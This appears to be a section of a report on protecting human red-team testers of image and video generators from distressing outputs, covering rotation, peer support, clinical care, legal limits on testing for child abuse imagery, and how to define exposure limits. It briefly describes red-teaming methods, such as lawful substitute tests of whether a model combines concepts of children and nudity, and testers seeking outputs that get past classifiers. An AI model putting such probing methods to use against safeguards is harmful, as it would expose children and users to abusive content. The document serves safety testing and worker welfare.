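Rotation, in which testers take turns on the worst material, has only weak support. Pendse and colleagues recommend giving each tester a variety of projects, because social workers who repeatedly see the same kind of case can become emotionally exhausted. Moderators who didn't see distressing material every day were less distressed than those who did, though perhaps for other reasons.

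Rotating four testers through 40 hours of violent clips can cut each person's exposure to 10 hours, but the team still watches 40 hours in total. Rotation reduces the total harm only if later hours harm a person more than earlier ones. That is plausible, since people may need time to recover, but nobody has measured it.

Rotation can also be unfair. A woman interviewed by Ren and colleagues said her company moved men off AI-generated pornography after they complained that it affected their health and sex lives. She said managers gradually gave all of that work to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. A company should therefore record who takes over the material as well as who gets a break from it.

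Peer support has somewhat better evidence. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey in which moderators who talked to their coworkers were less distressed. Talking may help, or less distressed people may find it easier to talk. It can also harm the listener, and one tester Ren and colleagues interviewed felt partly responsible for harming coworkers' mental health. Discussing how a session felt without describing the scene in detail might reduce that harm, and might also be easier to reconcile with a confidentiality agreement.

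In the same moderator survey, distress was lower where mental health services were available, but not reliably lower among those who used them. People who seek help are usually in a worse state to begin with, so this doesn't mean that clinical care fails. Care may also work less well when workers distrust it. Moderators have told researchers that they feared counsellors would report to their employer, and several in Africa said this had happened.

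A company should offer testers clinical care without waiting for a PTSD diagnosis, because a tester who has seen only fictional killings might not meet the DSM-5's exposure criterion.

### Legal limits on test material

A tester can legally ask a generator for a hammer attack, but not for child sexual abuse material. No US federal law protects companies or researchers who create such images to test a model, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025). Arkansas exempts this testing from its own law, but testers there could still face federal charges. Thorn tests less than it would like because it isn't sure what is allowed.

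Testers therefore use lawful substitutes, as Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) explains. For example, they can check separately whether a model can produce a picture of a child and a picture of a naked adult. Thorn suggests that a model that can make both can probably combine them. These substitutes are much milder than what an offender might produce, so testers who cope well with them may not cope well with the real material.

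Removing one of the two concepts from the training data may not make a model safe, so the milder test can give false reassurance. Mithani reports early results from researchers who filtered out about 94% of the training images of one concept, such as children. The model could still combine that concept with another, for example to produce an image of a child wearing glasses.

Testers can also generate illegal images by accident, and US companies must report them. The Tech Coalition recommends working out the reporting procedure in advance but doesn't advise on how to look after the tester. These images may be especially upsetting because the tester had no reason to expect them. Sending one to a colleague for a second opinion could be a crime. A good procedure would tell the tester whom to alert, let someone else handle the report, and offer support the same day.

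Governments may soon let some testers see much worse material. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks American states to protect good-faith work to prevent child abuse images. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) announced plans to let authorised developers and charities test models for child abuse imagery, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. A group of experts is to help protect the testers' wellbeing.

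The British plan depends on further regulations. Hanson (2025) writes in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that these would create a defence for testers whom the Secretary of State has authorised. The law firm DWF's guide, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), reports that the bill became law on 29 April 2026 but that only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June.

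Such a defence would probably make generators safer but make the work more harmful to testers. Employers would need support in place before the first test and couldn't rely on records from the years when testers saw only substitutes.

### What an hourly limit allows

Pendse and colleagues borrow a comparison from journalism, in which disturbing footage is like radiation and workers should track their dose. Unlike radiation, violent media has no agreed unit. A company could count minutes, items or distinct scenes, and the choice makes a large difference.

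Suppose one reviewer looks at generated stills for five seconds each and another watches ten-second clips, both without pauses. In an hour, the first sees 720 stills and the second sees 360 clips. If the stills come in batches of ten versions of the same scene, and the clips in pairs, the first reviewer sees 72 different scenes and the second sees 180. The table shows when each would have to stop under three possible limits.

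| Limit | Reviewer of stills stops after | Reviewer of clips stops after |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes (720 stills, 72 scenes) | 60 minutes (360 clips, 180 scenes) |
| 360 items | 30 minutes (360 stills, 36 scenes) | 60 minutes (360 clips, 180 scenes) |
| 72 distinct scenes | 60 minutes (720 stills, 72 scenes) | 24 minutes (144 clips, 72 scenes) |

The limit on items is stricter for stills than for clips. The limit on scenes is stricter for clips, but different batch sizes could reverse this. For example, if every still showed a new scene, the first reviewer would reach 72 scenes in six minutes.

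Manual testers go through items much more slowly. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues averaged about 27 exchanges with a chatbot in 45 minutes, or one every 100 seconds, because they also had to think, type and keep records. A limit of 360 items would never affect them. A time limit would have to specify whether it covers the whole session or only the time when harmful material is on the screen. Counting the whole session makes more sense if imagining and asking for the material are part of the harm.

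The evidence doesn't support a particular number for any of these limits. It best supports counting distinct scenes, because content seemed to matter more than length in the film experiments, though none of them tested this directly. A plain count would treat a shove and a beheading as equal, so it would be better to count only scenes above a certain severity.

Counting items is the least supported way to measure exposure. Ten nearly identical pictures of one body are unlikely to do ten times as much harm as one, although seeing the body repeatedly might make it harder to forget.

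Minutes are a poor measure of exposure, but a time limit is easy to enforce, ensures that people get breaks, and doesn't require anyone to rate the material first. A company could reasonably set an overall time limit and a stricter limit on severe scenes.

### Limits by form, content or individual response

Some companies might prefer a stricter limit for video with sound than for stills, since video is slightly more arousing and reviewers often have to watch it to the end. The rule would be simple to apply because software can tell videos from stills without anyone viewing them.

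But the difference in arousal is too small to justify a large difference in hours. An hour of silent clips of minor scuffles is surely easier to bear than an hour of photographs of torture, yet a rule based on form alone would allow more hours of the photographs. Testers who reached the video limit might also switch to stills or text and keep requesting the same scenes.

Limits based on content avoid this problem, but they require judging the content. An AI classifier could sort outputs by likely severity before a person sees them, and manual testers can roughly predict an output from their request. Both methods will sometimes be wrong. Because red-teamers look for outputs that get past classifiers, the worst unexpected outputs may have low severity scores.

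The number of intrusions also varied enormously between people in the film experiments, so any limit set for the average tester will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Regular, confidential questions about sleep, intrusions and how distressing they are could show who needs to stop sooner.

Individual monitoring depends on honest answers. A contractor who expects to lose work by admitting to nightmares will probably say everything is fine. Testers may also want to continue when a session is harming them. Fourteen of the 20 people in the study by Kim and colleagues wanted more than 45 minutes, even though distress had risen sharply across the group. Monitoring therefore can't replace a fixed limit, and it will work better if managers never see the answers and testers keep their pay when they stop.

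An output's format is more useful for deciding how a tester first sees it than for deciding how many hours the tester works. Clips could open muted and paused in a small window, with a short description of what they probably show. The same limit on severe scenes could apply to stills, clips and recordings until a trial with testers supports setting separate limits.
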